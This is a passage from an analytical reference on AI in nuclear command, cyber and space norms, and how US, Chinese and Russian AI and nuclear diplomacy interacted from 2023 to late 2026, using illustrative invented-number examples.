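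Inspectors would also be unwelcome. To find out whether AI influences a warning, they would have to learn where the data comes from, how the system combines it, and what would make it report an attack. Anyone who knew this would know a good deal about how to blind or fool the system. This is an extreme case of the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe.

The lack of verification matters less for the decision to use nuclear weapons than for the steps before it. Leaders have strong reasons not to let a machine start a nuclear war, so most would probably keep that decision in human hands without a promise. There may be exceptions. Payne cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because humans have less control over them. A government that feared losing its leaders in a first strike might also be tempted to automate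 retaliation. In those cases, a public promise could help by giving officials who oppose automation something to cite.

Governments are much more tempted to use AI to detect attacks, assess them and draw up options than to let it decide whether to use nuclear weapons. AI may be faster at those earlier tasks and sometimes better, and a government that holds back can't tell whether its rival is doing the same. The promise is therefore easiest to trust for the final decision, where governments give up the least by keeping it.

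### Turning the promise into procedures

Shanahan calls the 2024 statement an important starting point and wants governments to take on the harder task of turning it into concrete risk-reduction measures. *AI and Nuclear Command* (Arms Control Today, 2026) similarly argues that human launch authority will be meaningful only if cooperative security agreements turn the broad principle into operational safeguards.

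Governments could begin with the published policies that the General Assembly has requested. To add much to a general promise of "human control", a policy would need to specify which steps may use AI and what people must do before they accept its output. For example, a government could require officers to look at the sensor data and record their own judgement before they see the AI's output. It could forbid any system from raising the alert level on evidence from only one kind of sensor. It could also require every list of options to include waiting and contacting the other side.

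A government can test some of this in its own forces. Staff could insert errors into the machine's output during exercises and count how often officers notice. In the false-alarm example, that would measure *r*, the share of false alarms that officers reject. If *r* fell from 90% to 20% after a new system arrived, the government would know that human control had weakened, even though nobody's formal authority had changed.

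Rivals could not confirm the results, but they could compare procedures without revealing how their sensors work. A detailed procedure is also somewhat harder to fake than a slogan, because a government has to write it into manuals and train many people to follow it, and a rival's intelligence service has a better chance of noticing if nobody does. A country that makes its own officers less likely to accept a false alarm is safer even if its rival does nothing. Jiang has suggested further additions to the American-Chinese commitment, along with wider nuclear assurances.

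### How much nuclear danger the promise removes

A promise of human control is a form of nuclear risk reduction, because it makes one route to nuclear war less likely. In its narrow form, the promise covers launches that no person chose. It doesn't cover a launch that a person orders because of a false warning, or one that a well-informed leader orders deliberately while losing a war. It also doesn't limit warheads, missile defences or the forces that make one side fear a disarming strike, and it doesn't stop a third party from hacking into a command system.

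Extending the worked example near the start of this reference gives a rough estimate of this effect, again with invented numbers. Suppose launches chosen by machines account for 1% of the danger of nuclear war, and the promise prevents half of them. The promise then cuts the danger by 0.5%. The launcher treaty in that example would cut the danger by 20%, so adopting the promise would be a mistake if it lowered the treaty's chances by more than 2.5 percentage points.

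Suppose that leaders acting on bad information account for another 20% of the danger, and that proper safeguards for detection, assessment and options would prevent a quarter of those cases, cutting the total danger by 5%. The treaty, with its 20% chance of succeeding, had an expected benefit of 4%, so the safeguards would be worth adopting even if they ended the treaty's chances. Nobody knows the true shares, and they could easily be much smaller. But the gap between the two versions is a good reason to put diplomatic effort into procedures for using AI before the decision, instead of seeking more signatures for the principle that a human will make it.

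## Whether cyber and space norms reduce nuclear danger

Even if a state promises that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons, those people rely on warning systems that hackers can corrupt and satellites that missiles can destroy. Governments have agreed on norms for cyberspace and proposed several for space, but few of these norms mention nuclear weapons. A norm reduces nuclear danger if it makes a state that follows it less likely to cause or misread a nuclear crisis.

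### How a conventional attack can look nuclear

Entanglement means that nuclear and non-nuclear forces share systems, so an attack on one may look like an attack on the other. American infrared satellites, for example, detect both nuclear missiles from another continent and the shorter-range conventional missiles that an enemy might fire at an air base.

Suppose two nuclear-armed states are fighting over an island. The attacker plans to hit the defender's air bases with conventional missiles. So that the bases get no warning, its cyber unit breaks into the ground station that receives data from the defender's warning satellites and shuts it down. The defender used the same station to detect nuclear attacks, so it has now lost its satellite warning of both conventional and nuclear strikes. The cyber unit may not have known this. Perkovich, Levite and colleagues (2021) point out in *China-U.S.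 Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* that the people who run cyber operations and those who run nuclear command systems tend to work apart and in great secrecy, so neither group fully appreciates the risks.

The defender's officers see only a blank screen and cannot tell why. The attacker may be about to launch conventional or nuclear missiles, or its spies may have broken something while copying data. A third country may be posing as the attacker, or the station may have failed. The defender might move its mobile nuclear missiles out of their bases as a precaution, and the attacker would then have to guess whether the defender was preparing to launch them.

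Ariga's *Integrated Technologies, Fragmented Governance* describes similar risks around Korea and Taiwan, where missiles arrive within minutes and interference that destroys nothing can still be dangerous because it makes commanders doubt their data. Acton (2018) gives the example of Russia's early-warning radars, which also track objects in space. The United States might therefore bomb them in a conventional war to protect its satellites, and Moscow might conclude that its nuclear forces would be attacked next.

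An example with invented numbers shows how hard it is for a defender to guess whether an attack on its satellites will be followed by a nuclear strike. Suppose there are 1,000 crises like the one over the island. In ten of them the attacker is about to use nuclear weapons, and in nine of those it blinds the satellites first. In the other 990 it has no such plan, but it still blinds the satellites in 30% of them, or 297, for conventional reasons. The satellites are therefore blinded 306 times, and a nuclear strike follows in nine of those cases, or about 3%. A defender confident that its missiles would survive a strike should wait, but one that fears losing them might not.

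If both states adopted a norm against interfering with warning satellites, and commanders fighting a conventional war obeyed it, the harmless blank screens would fall from 297 to perhaps ten, caused by faults, mistakes and third parties. But an attacker planning a nuclear strike would ignore the norm, so nine of the remaining 19 blank screens would precede a nuclear strike. Blank screens would be much rarer, but each would be much more frightening, because the chance that it preceded a strike would have risen from about 3% to nearly 50%. The norm is well worth having if leaders would have overreacted to even a few of the 297 harmless cases. If they would wait at 3% but launch at nearly 50%, it could make matters worse, unless it came with a quick and believable way to explain an accident.

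### The eleven cyber norms

In 2015, experts from 20 countries, including seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for cyberspace. The table paraphrases the list in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) and adds a judgement of how much each norm would help in a nuclear crisis.

| Norm | What states should do | Help in a nuclear crisis, if states kept it |
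|---|---|---|
| a | Cooperate to increase stability and prevent harmful practices | Too general to guide anyone |
| b | Consider all relevant information after an incident, including its context and the difficulty of identifying the culprit | Considerable, as it discourages hasty conclusions |
| c | Not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts | Some, against third parties |
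| d | Exchange information and prosecute terrorist and criminal use | Slight |
| e | Respect human rights and privacy online | None |
| f | Not damage critical infrastructure, or impair its services to the public, in breach of international law | Some, for civilian networks that command systems also use |
| g | Protect their own critical infrastructure | Some, for the same networks |
| h | Help states whose critical infrastructure is under attack, and curb attacks from their own territory on request | Some, if they respond in time |
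| i | Keep supply chains secure and prevent the spread of malicious tools | Slight, and slow |
| j | Report software flaws and share remedies | Slight, and slow |
| k | Not harm other states' cyber emergency teams, or use their own for attacks | Some, as it keeps technical contacts intact |

None of the eleven norms mentions nuclear command systems. Norm f comes closest, but it covers infrastructure that provides services to the public. That would include a power grid that also supplies a missile base, but probably not a military ground station. The experts also said the norms don't restrict action that international law otherwise allows, and in wartime a military ground station is normally a lawful target. The cyber unit in the example could therefore blind the satellites without breaking norm f.

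A government could try to close this gap by declaring its nuclear command systems critical infrastructure. The *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report* (2025) confirms that each state decides what counts as critical. But the phrase about services to the public would remain, and a detailed declaration would tell hackers where to look.

Treaties do only a little better. Crawford (2026), in *The Need for an International Law-Informed Code of Conduct*, finds that no treaty specifically mentions nuclear command, control and communications. However, a 1971 American-Soviet agreement covers part of the subject without using the term. It requires each side to notify the other immediately of signs of interference with its missile-warning systems or related communications, if this could create a risk of nuclear war. This comes much closer than any of the eleven norms to what the defender in the example needs,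 because it gives officers a reason to call before they act. China and the United States have no equivalent. New START also barred Washington and Moscow from interfering with each other's verification satellites, but that obligation lapsed with the treaty.

### Four more years of talks

A UN working group open to every country met from 2021 to 2025 to develop the norms further. Delegations spoke about them more than 800 times, according to *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour* (Kastelic, 2026), but agreed on no new ones. Russia, Iran, Pakistan and others wanted a binding treaty. The United States, Germany, Canada and others replied that the real problem was poor compliance with existing norms.

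Kastelic lists dozens of proposals for new norms. China wanted all countries to commit to the non-proliferation of offensive cyber technology, and South Africa wanted protection against AI-powered attacks. The list isn't exhaustive, but nuclear command systems don't appear in any of the proposals on it. China's omission is surprising because its strategists worry about American hackers disabling its missiles.

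Delegations also split over norm b, the most useful of the eleven for avoiding a misreading. Some insisted that each state may decide for itself who attacked it. China, Cuba and Pakistan wanted an impartial international body to decide, and Russia said that accusations must rest on "undisputable technical facts". The final report doesn't record the discussion. In a nuclear crisis an international body would probably be too slow, but the Russian standard points to a real difficulty, since leaders would have to act long before anyone had such facts. Perkovich and colleagues mention malware from the 2018 Winter Olympics that carried forged signs of North Korean authorship. Investigators eventually traced it to Russian hackers, but a government with half an hour to decide might have blamed North Korea.

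The working group created a worldwide directory of officials to contact about cyber incidents. It opened in May 2024, and the UN tests it every six months. The defender in the example could use it to ask about the blank screen, but the official who answered would probably know little about nuclear forces, and an attacker's denial might not be credible.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 11 July 2025, and the General Assembly endorsed it in a resolution later that year, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. A permanent forum called the Global Mechanism then took over and held its first substantive session in July 2026. It will work in five-year cycles and decide by consensus, so any state can block a decision. States' objections have already kept out 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied to attend. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global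 Mechanism on ICT Security* advises judging the forum by how far states implement the existing norms, for instance by turning the directory into a working crisis channel. Specialist groups on cyber threats and on training were due to meet for the first time on 7 December 2026.

### Testing compliance on alleged breaches

American officials accuse Chinese hackers of several campaigns, of which Volt Typhoon is the most relevant here. American agencies said in 2024 that its hackers had lodged themselves in communications, energy, transport and water networks so that they could disrupt them in a crisis. China denies this. Jiang recounts that in October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security said it had evidence that the American National Security Agency had been attacking China's National Time Service Center since 2022. The centre keeps the country's standard time, which communications and power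 networks depend on.

Norm f prohibits damaging infrastructure or impairing its use, but China and the United States mainly accuse each other of intrusions that could do this later. An intruder who has not yet done either has arguably not broken the norm. If both accusations are true, each government could be complying with the letter of norm f while doing what would most alarm the other in a crisis, so compliance would be a poor measure of nuclear danger.

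UN negotiators routinely leave espionage off the agenda and discuss offensive operations only in general terms. *UN Norms*, from the London defence institute RUSI, argues that this made agreement possible but kept the most important problems out of the talks. It suggests a new norm against placing malware on another state's infrastructure in peacetime for later disruption. This would prohibit what the US government says Volt Typhoon did. The victim could also find evidence of a violation in its own networks, although malware for spying and malware for sabotage may look alike.

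In 2015 China and the United States made their one specific promise to each other about hacking, which was not to steal trade secrets for the benefit of their companies. RUSI says the deal collapsed within months, when Chinese hackers resumed such theft and Washington did not object. It failed partly because the two governments disagreed about when national security justified stealing commercial technology. A promise not to hack nuclear systems could fail in the same way if they disagreed about which systems were nuclear.

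### What American and Chinese experts could agree on

Perkovich and colleagues tried to deal with that problem. The study came out of several years of meetings between teams from the Carnegie Endowment in Washington and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, which published it in English and Chinese in April 2021. Both teams consulted former or serving officials but used only public information. They thought four kinds of situation deserved the most attention:

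- Spying inside the core of the other side's nuclear command system.
- Spying in shared systems that also support nuclear command.
- Attacking shared systems with no intention of affecting their nuclear functions, as in the example above.
- A crisis in which one side already suspects the other's intentions and doubts its own defences.

Nobody deliberately attacks a nuclear command system in any of these cases, but spying on one requires the same access as attacking it.

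The study's main option for restraint is for the two governments to promise not to enter the core of each other's command systems. It describes three ways to decide what counts as the core. The governments could agree on a general description, exchange lists, or define nothing in advance. Under the third approach, a government that found an intruder in a system it considered essential would tell the other, which would be expected to withdraw. This keeps the layout of the systems secret, but the government would have to reveal that it had spotted the intruder, which intelligence agencies hate to do.

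The Chinese participants generally welcomed such promises, while most of the Americans thought them inadvisable or impractical. The study's summary doesn't fully explain the American view, but it does describe how valuable spying on a command system can be, since it may show whether an enemy is preparing to strike. This is a serious argument against a strict ban, because finding no preparations can calm a government that would otherwise fear the worst. A state that kept the promise would be less likely to frighten its rival, but without that reassurance it might become more easily frightened itself.

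The two teams reversed roles on third parties. The Americans stressed the value of promises to control hackers who work for a government, operate from its territory or use its tools, while the Chinese doubted that this was feasible in the political climate. The study also raises the possibility of requiring senior leaders to approve any operation against nuclear command systems. This would be hard to verify, but a state that did it would be less likely to enter those systems by mistake, whatever its rival did. Jiang reports that the two governments did not include the study's points in the policies they agreed.

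### Tests that leave debris

In November 2021, Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a ground-launched missile, creating more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris. China had done the same in 2007, creating even more debris, and the United States and India had also destroyed their own satellites. In April 2022, the United States pledged to conduct no more destructive tests with such missiles. By the end of 2023, more than 35 states had made the pledge, including Britain and France but not China, Russia or India.

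In December 2022 the General Assembly called on all states to pledge not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles. The vote was 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions. China and Russia voted against and India abstained. China objected, correctly, that the pledge leaves states free to develop, produce and use the weapons. A state could keep the pledge and still build hundreds of these missiles, fire them in a war, and jam or hack satellites at any time.

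The promise not to conduct destructive anti-satellite tests is easy to check because ground radars can track the debris from a test. But it would do little to prevent a nuclear crisis. Many missile-warning satellites orbit about 36,000 kilometres up, far above the debris from a test in low orbit. The promise helps mainly by reducing the chance that debris destroys another military satellite at a tense moment and its owner suspects an attack. This benefit will matter more as the United States puts missile-tracking satellites into lower orbits.

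### Weapons in orbit

China and Russia prefer their draft treaty, which would ban weapons in orbit and the use of force against satellites. The table compares the draft with the test pledge and with a resolution on nuclear weapons in orbit that the United States and Japan put to the Security Council in April 2024.

| Action | Test pledge | Chinese-Russian draft treaty | 2024 resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
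| Destroying one's own satellite in a missile test | Prohibits | Allows | Does not address |
| Destroying another state's satellite | Does not address | Prohibits, except in self-defence | Does not address |
| Building missiles on the ground that can hit satellites | Allows | Allows | Does not address |
| Putting non-nuclear weapons in orbit | Does not address | Prohibits | Does not address |
| Putting nuclear weapons in orbit | Does not address | Prohibits | Prohibits |

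If states complied with it, the draft treaty would do the most to prevent the crisis over the island, because an attacker would not fire at warning satellites. But states would be most tempted to break or reinterpret the rule in a war, when they could claim self-defence. The draft has no verification measures and leaves them for a possible later protocol. Weapons would also be hard to define, because any satellite that can manoeuvre can ram another. Jiang complains that Starlink satellites have repeatedly approached China's space station without China knowing why, which suggests that intentions in orbit would be hard to judge.

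The 2024 resolution followed American claims that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites, which Moscow denied. A nuclear explosion in low orbit could disable many countries' satellites, including some that armed forces rely on. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 already bans placing such a weapon in orbit. The resolution would have reaffirmed that ban and called on states not to develop weapons for placement in orbit. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members voted for it and China abstained, but Russia vetoed it.

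Russia argued that the text should have covered weapons of every kind in space. Russia and China proposed an amendment to that effect, which failed with seven votes for, seven against and one abstention. A separate Russian resolution also failed in May. That December, the General Assembly passed a text on weapons of mass destruction in space by a large majority, but the text is not binding.

Russia's vote against the resolution is the clearest case so far of a government invoking a broad technology rule to reject a narrow nuclear one. It would count as displacement if Russia would otherwise have voted in favour. That seems unlikely, because Russia had a weapons programme to protect if the American claims were true, and little wish to endorse a text that implied them if they were false. The norm against putting nuclear weapons in orbit is the one space norm that was already law. It is also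 the most valuable for reducing nuclear danger, because keeping those weapons out of orbit would remove one way to blind several countries at once.

The treaty was still a draft in 2026. In late 2024, governments merged two rival UN groups on space weapons into one, which is due to work until 2028.

### Golden Dome

For many years, the United States generally presented the defence of its own territory against missiles as protection from small states such as North Korea, and relied on nuclear deterrence against Russia and China. In January 2025, Donald Trump ordered a system, now called Golden Dome, to defend against all of them. It is to include interceptors in orbit that would hit missiles soon after launch. China and Russia condemned the plan in a joint statement in May 2025, saying it would turn space into a place for weapons and armed conflict.

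Washington sees the orbital interceptors as a defence against growing arsenals, while Beijing sees them as weapons in space and a threat to its ability to retaliate. Both Chinese complaints concern the same hardware, so a rule on space weapons could also settle the nuclear complaint. In the earlier example, if orbital interceptors were the reason the required arsenal rose from 200 warheads to 500, banning them would remove the reason for the increase. The draft treaty, which does not mention warheads, would then serve part of the purpose of nuclear arms control.

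It is doubtful that the interceptors could stop many missiles. They circle the Earth in low orbit, so at any moment most are out of range of a given launch site. If one in a hundred were in range (an invented figure), firing one at each of ten missiles from that site would require 1,000 interceptors in orbit, and ten more missiles would require another 1,000. China could probably add missiles more cheaply than the United States could add interceptors. But the interceptors would look much more effective against the few missiles left after an American first strike, which is the case that worries Beijing.

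Orbital interceptors would also add to entanglement. In a war over Taiwan, China might attack American communications satellites for purely conventional reasons. If some of those satellites carried interceptors, as Jiang fears, or if Chinese officers couldn't tell which ones did, the attack might also open a gap in American missile defences. Washington would then have to decide whether China was trying to cut off communications with American troops or clear a path for nuclear missiles.

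China and the United States each favour rules that would mostly restrict the other. The draft treaty would ban American interceptors in orbit but not China's ground-launched missiles. The pledge against destructive tests would allow the interceptors but stop China from fully testing the missiles that could shoot them down. The two governments could conceivably trade a ban on interceptors in orbit for an end to destructive tests, but that would not limit the number of Chinese warheads, which Washington most wants to limit. If diplomats treat Golden Dome only as a space issue, the United States would be giving up a missile defence programme in the hope that China then builds fewer weapons. Treating it as a nuclear issue would require China to discuss its arsenal, which it has so far refused to do.

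## How the AI and nuclear talks have moved together or apart since 2023

The United States and China last held a meeting devoted to nuclear arms control in November 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Since then the two governments have affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons, agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, and joined Russia in promising a dialogue on nuclear risks. This period is a fair test of whether AI talks replace nuclear ones, because the two governments dealt with each other on both subjects and had a nuclear meeting to build on.

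| Date | Subject | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Nuclear | American and Chinese officials met on arms control |
| July 2024 | Nuclear | China ended the talks, citing American arms sales to Taiwan |
| November 2024 | AI and nuclear | Biden and Xi made their statement on human control |
| October 2025 | AI | China raised AI when Trump and Xi met in South Korea |
| Early 2026 | Nuclear | Washington, by its own account, sent Russia and China proposals |
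| May 2026 | Nuclear | Trump raised "denuclearization" in Beijing; the NPT conference ended without an agreed text |
| September 2026 | AI | The two governments agreed on an AI dialogue and an incident channel |
| 19 November 2026 | Nuclear | China, Russia and the United States promised a dialogue on nuclear risks |

### From the 2023 meeting to the 2024 statement

There was no follow-up to the November 2023 meeting. In July 2024 China ended the talks, citing American arms sales to Taiwan (Davenport 2026, *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*). Four months later, Biden and Xi made their statement on AI and nuclear weapons.

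Diplomats were already working on AI when China ended the nuclear talks in July 2024, so the end of those talks does not explain why they turned to it. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), a commentary from a security think tank in Washington, says the statement followed "a year of grinding diplomacy". That puts the start of the work around November 2023, when the nuclear officials met. The two governments also held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024.

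The AI talks then stalled too. China raised AI as an area for cooperation when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but the two leaders did not discuss it in depth. CNAS reported in May 2026 that no further talks had taken place.

### The American proposals and the Beijing summit

In January 2026 Trump said he would seek arms control negotiations with both Xi and Putin. On 29 April Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said the United States had already given Russia and China "detailed proposals" for first steps, including on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing. Diplomats told Arms Control Today they could not confirm that Washington had delivered anything in writing.

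Trump discussed the subject with Xi in Beijing on 14 and 15 May. On the flight home he told reporters he had received "a very positive response" to the idea of denuclearization, though he didn't want to say that anybody had committed to it. He denied that he was proposing to extend New START and involve China in some way, but gave few details of his proposal. The Chinese foreign minister's statement on the visit did not mention nuclear arms control.

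The minister did announce an understanding on "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", and the White House used similar words. Strategic stability normally means that neither side has a strong reason to strike first. Rust (2026) explains in *Trump and Xi Take a First Step Toward Better Relations* that Xi used the term much more broadly, to mean a peaceful relationship with cooperation, limited competition and manageable differences. Rust considers even the word "competition" a concession, because Xi had told the American secretary of state in 2023 that great-power competition did not suit the times.

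The phrase matters for nuclear talks because Beijing wants better relations before guardrails, while Washington wants guardrails first. Washington also wants its guardrails "siloed", so that a quarrel over Taiwan doesn't interrupt a conversation about nuclear accidents, but Beijing has broken off talks to protest American conduct on other issues. Rust thinks progress on nuclear dialogue would be more likely if Washington showed commitment to the new framework across the relationship, though China would still want Washington to accept mutual vulnerability.

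Trump also broke with American practice on Taiwan. Ronald Reagan had assured Taiwan's leaders in 1982 that Washington would not discuss arms sales to them with Beijing, but Trump discussed them with Xi. On 15 May he told Fox News that he was holding an arms package "in abeyance", that its fate depended on China, and that it was "a very good negotiating chip". Reuters valued the package at $14 billion, and Trump at about $12 billion. He had put the arms sales, which China had named as the obstacle in 2024, up for negotiation.

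### The NPT Review Conference

The NPT's members held their review conference in New York from 27 April to 22 May, and the Beijing summit took place during its third week. Yeaw announced the American proposals at the conference, which ended without an agreed text, as the previous two had in 2015 and 2022.

The NPT review conference works by consensus, so one member can block a final document that all the others accept. Russia alone did so in 2022, over passages about nuclear power plants in Ukraine. We therefore can't tell from the lack of a final document in 2026 how far the members agreed on AI, or whether attention to AI kept them from agreeing on anything else.

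Governments' requests to the conference are more informative. In the recommendations quoted earlier, the twelve countries of the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative treated new technologies as one part of nuclear risk reduction, so these countries, at least, saw no need to choose between technology and nuclear measures.

### The AI channel

The AI channel came out of trade diplomacy. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the September exchanges on AI took place during consultations on economic and trade issues. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (2026) reports that American officials announced plans for an AI incident line before Trump and Xi met in Washington on 24 September. The two governments confirmed the line at the end of the visit.

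ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical. Both promise a dialogue on "risks and benefits", with a session in or by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The main difference is that the American text calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese text calls it AI. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the American term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

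On 10 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

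The channel was still mostly a plan. By 17 November neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Two days later Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. The Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump* (Xiong, 2026), says Xi urged closer coordination on AI's security risks and said AI must always remain under human control, but it does not report a session of the new dialogue.

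The 2026 dialogue, as Bessent described it, is mainly about the safety of advanced models, whereas Biden and Xi's 2024 statement addressed one military use of AI, the decision to use nuclear weapons. CNAS wanted Trump to reaffirm that commitment and have experts work out what it means in practice. The two governments have resumed talking about AI, but on a subject further from nuclear weapons.

Another result of the September summit may be closer to nuclear risk reduction. China's foreign ministry said the two countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication and crisis prevention between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese statement gave few details, but if the memorandum works, it would connect military officers, whereas the AI talks have so far gone through officials who deal with trade.

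### The Shenzhen declaration

On 19 November 2026 Xi, Putin and Trump met and issued a four-point declaration. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text. The first three points concern reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined petroleum, and the International Criminal Court. The fourth reaffirms that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a formula that Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev endorsed in 1985. It also commits all three governments to "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons".

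That sentence contains the only new nuclear commitment in the declaration. It sets no limits on weapons, no date for a first meeting and no agenda beyond the two topics it names. The declaration does not mention AI, cyberspace or outer space.

The leaders said more about nuclear weapons outside the text. In televised opening remarks, Trump said the three countries were "uniquely positioned" to discuss reducing their nuclear arsenals. That morning he had told Fox News that China was building nuclear weapons "hot and heavy" and had offered to stop if the United States cut its arsenal by 2,000. He said a country needs only about ten, but that deep cuts would be hard for him.

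A cut of 2,000 would remove roughly half of the American stockpile. If Trump was describing a real offer, it would be a notable change, because China had put a number on its old demand for deep American cuts. But Trump often paraphrases loosely, and Xi's published remarks contain no such offer. Xi called for nuclear weapons to be "completely prohibited and thoroughly destroyed over time", which is standard Chinese policy. The Arms Control Association points out that Xi did not repeat the usual condition that Washington and Moscow must make deep cuts before China will join arms control. Xi may have dropped the condition deliberately to signal openness to talks, or may just have left it out of a short statement.

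Beijing and Moscow also had reasons to want the meeting even if it produced nothing on warheads, since a summit of three equals suits both governments. Xi described the three countries as the main victors of the Second World War and said they should protect the international order that followed. Putin's adviser Yuri Ushakov similarly recalled their wartime alliance.

There had been little follow-up by early December. The day after the summit, Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said there were no grounds for saying that formal nuclear talks would begin, either with Washington alone or among all three countries, Kommersant reported. He said the summit might bring detailed discussion closer, but thought it rash to treat security as only a matter of nuclear weapons when new kinds of weapons are appearing. On 25 November Ushakov said the foreign ministries would continue the leaders'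 work and could arrange contacts themselves, but that no three-way consultations were planned yet, according to the Russian news site Life.ru (2026).

Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026) suggests the meeting could have been either a turning point in history or "a quickly forgotten photo op". Ryabkov's and Ushakov's remarks make the second look somewhat more likely, but two weeks is too short a time to tell.

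### Was AI just the easier subject?

AI diplomacy may have continued in 2024 because it required less of the two governments than nuclear talks did. The human-control statement probably did not require either government to change its forces, and the 2026 channel commits them to even less until they decide what counts as an incident. CNAS calls military AI the "most tractable" of the AI issues between the two countries because both want to avoid unintended escalation.

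But the governments took a year to agree on one sentence in 2024, and then did not pursue the subject further. The nuclear promise from Shenzhen is no harder to keep, since it repeats a four-decade-old formula and commits three governments to talk. China could also have attended a second nuclear meeting in 2024 without disclosing or limiting anything.

Leaders choose loose promises over demanding ones on both AI and nuclear weapons because loose promises are easier to make. But this does not explain why China kept discussing AI in the summer of 2024 while refusing to discuss nuclear weapons.

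### Did AI fill the gap that Taiwan left?

Taiwan explains more of that difference. Withholding nuclear talks was a sensible way for China to protest against US arms sales to Taiwan, since Washington valued the talks and Beijing could do without them. China had less reason to stop the AI talks if it wanted them for itself, as its efforts to shape international AI rules suggest it did.

This account can be used to argue for displacement. The November 2024 statement gave Biden a result on nuclear risk shortly before he left office, and let Xi appear responsible while China was boycotting nuclear talks. Both leaders then had less reason to repair those talks, which is the credit mechanism described earlier. The order of events fits that mechanism.

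But the AI statement displaced nuclear talks only if, without it, China would have returned to them sooner or the United States would have pressed harder for them. None of the participants quoted here suggests either. The Trump administration later sent, or at least announced, nuclear proposals, raised the subject in Beijing and put it on the agenda in Shenzhen. The AI statement evidently did not satisfy it, although it may simply have given its predecessor's statement no credit. In his published remarks on nuclear weapons in Shenzhen, Xi called for their abolition and did not offer China's conduct on AI as a substitute.

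There is also some doubt that arms sales to Taiwan were China's real reason for leaving the nuclear talks. Chinese officials had long been suspicious of nuclear risk reduction, and the sales may have given them an excuse to leave talks they never wanted. If so, the talks would probably have ended anyway, and neither Taiwan nor AI was a main cause.

Events in 2026 offer a rough second test of the Taiwan explanation. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists Taiwan among the difficult questions left unresolved at the September summit, yet the two governments still agreed on the AI channel. AI talks therefore went ahead during a dispute over Taiwan both times. As for nuclear talks, Trump held back the arms package in May, then said in Shenzhen that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence and got a promise of nuclear dialogue the same day. This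 is consistent with Taiwan having been the obstacle, but Trump's summit diplomacy improved many other things at the same time.

### Did the AI talks help restart nuclear ones?

Washington and Beijing agreed on an AI channel in late September 2026, and less than eight weeks later they promised a nuclear dialogue with Russia. Supporters of technology norms can point to this sequence. The title of Kelly and colleagues' paper expresses the hope that such arrangements could build "a habit of talking" before a crisis, and that habit might carry over from one subject to another.

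Several facts count against this. The American push for nuclear talks, which Trump announced in January and raised with Xi in May, came before the AI channel. Russia is a party to the Shenzhen promise but not to the AI dialogue. The AI talks grew out of trade consultations, and the published accounts do not show the AI negotiators working on the nuclear declaration. The governments had also hardly had time to form a habit, because they had not yet said who would answer the channel.

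The AI talks may have helped in a weaker way. An agreement on AI helped make the September meeting look successful, which made it easier to hold another in November. But tariff reductions and farm purchases also helped in this way, and few people would consider them steps toward nuclear arms control.

The Arms Control Association reports another contact that may matter more. During 2026, American and Chinese officials met quietly on the margins of international gatherings to discuss the American accusation that China has resumed nuclear testing, which is about as contentious as any subject between the two governments. If these meetings led to others, AI would not have been necessary to bring nuclear officials together.

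### Better relations as a common cause

It is also possible that neither set of talks affected the other and both depended on relations between the two governments. In 2026 Trump and Xi met in May, September and November, and each meeting created pressure to announce something. They could show progress on trade, fentanyl, fraud and the return of illegal immigrants, as well as on AI and nuclear risk. In Shenzhen they agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship of "strategic stability", according to Xiong. Rust's account of Chinese thinking predicts this pattern, in which leaders first settle the general tone and particular agreements follow.

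The AI channel also followed weeks of calls from prominent people in technology and politics for stricter AI rules, according to ChinaTechNews. Those calls would have put AI on the September agenda even if no one had been discussing nuclear warheads.

Good relations between states can make AI and nuclear agreements look causally linked when they are not, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose relations are good in half of all years and bad in the other half, and neither kind of agreement affects the other. In a good year there is a 60% chance of an AI agreement and a 30% chance of a nuclear one. In a bad year the chances are 10% and 5%. Years with an AI agreement would still include a nuclear one about 26% of the time, against 13% for other years, because most AI agreements happen when relations are good. An observer might wrongly conclude that AI agreements double the chance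 of nuclear ones.

The same pattern could make AI and nuclear diplomacy appear to advance together even if AI agreements were displacing nuclear ones. If an AI agreement cut the chance of a nuclear one by a third, in good years and bad, about 18% of years with an AI agreement would still include a nuclear one, compared with 13% of years without an AI agreement.

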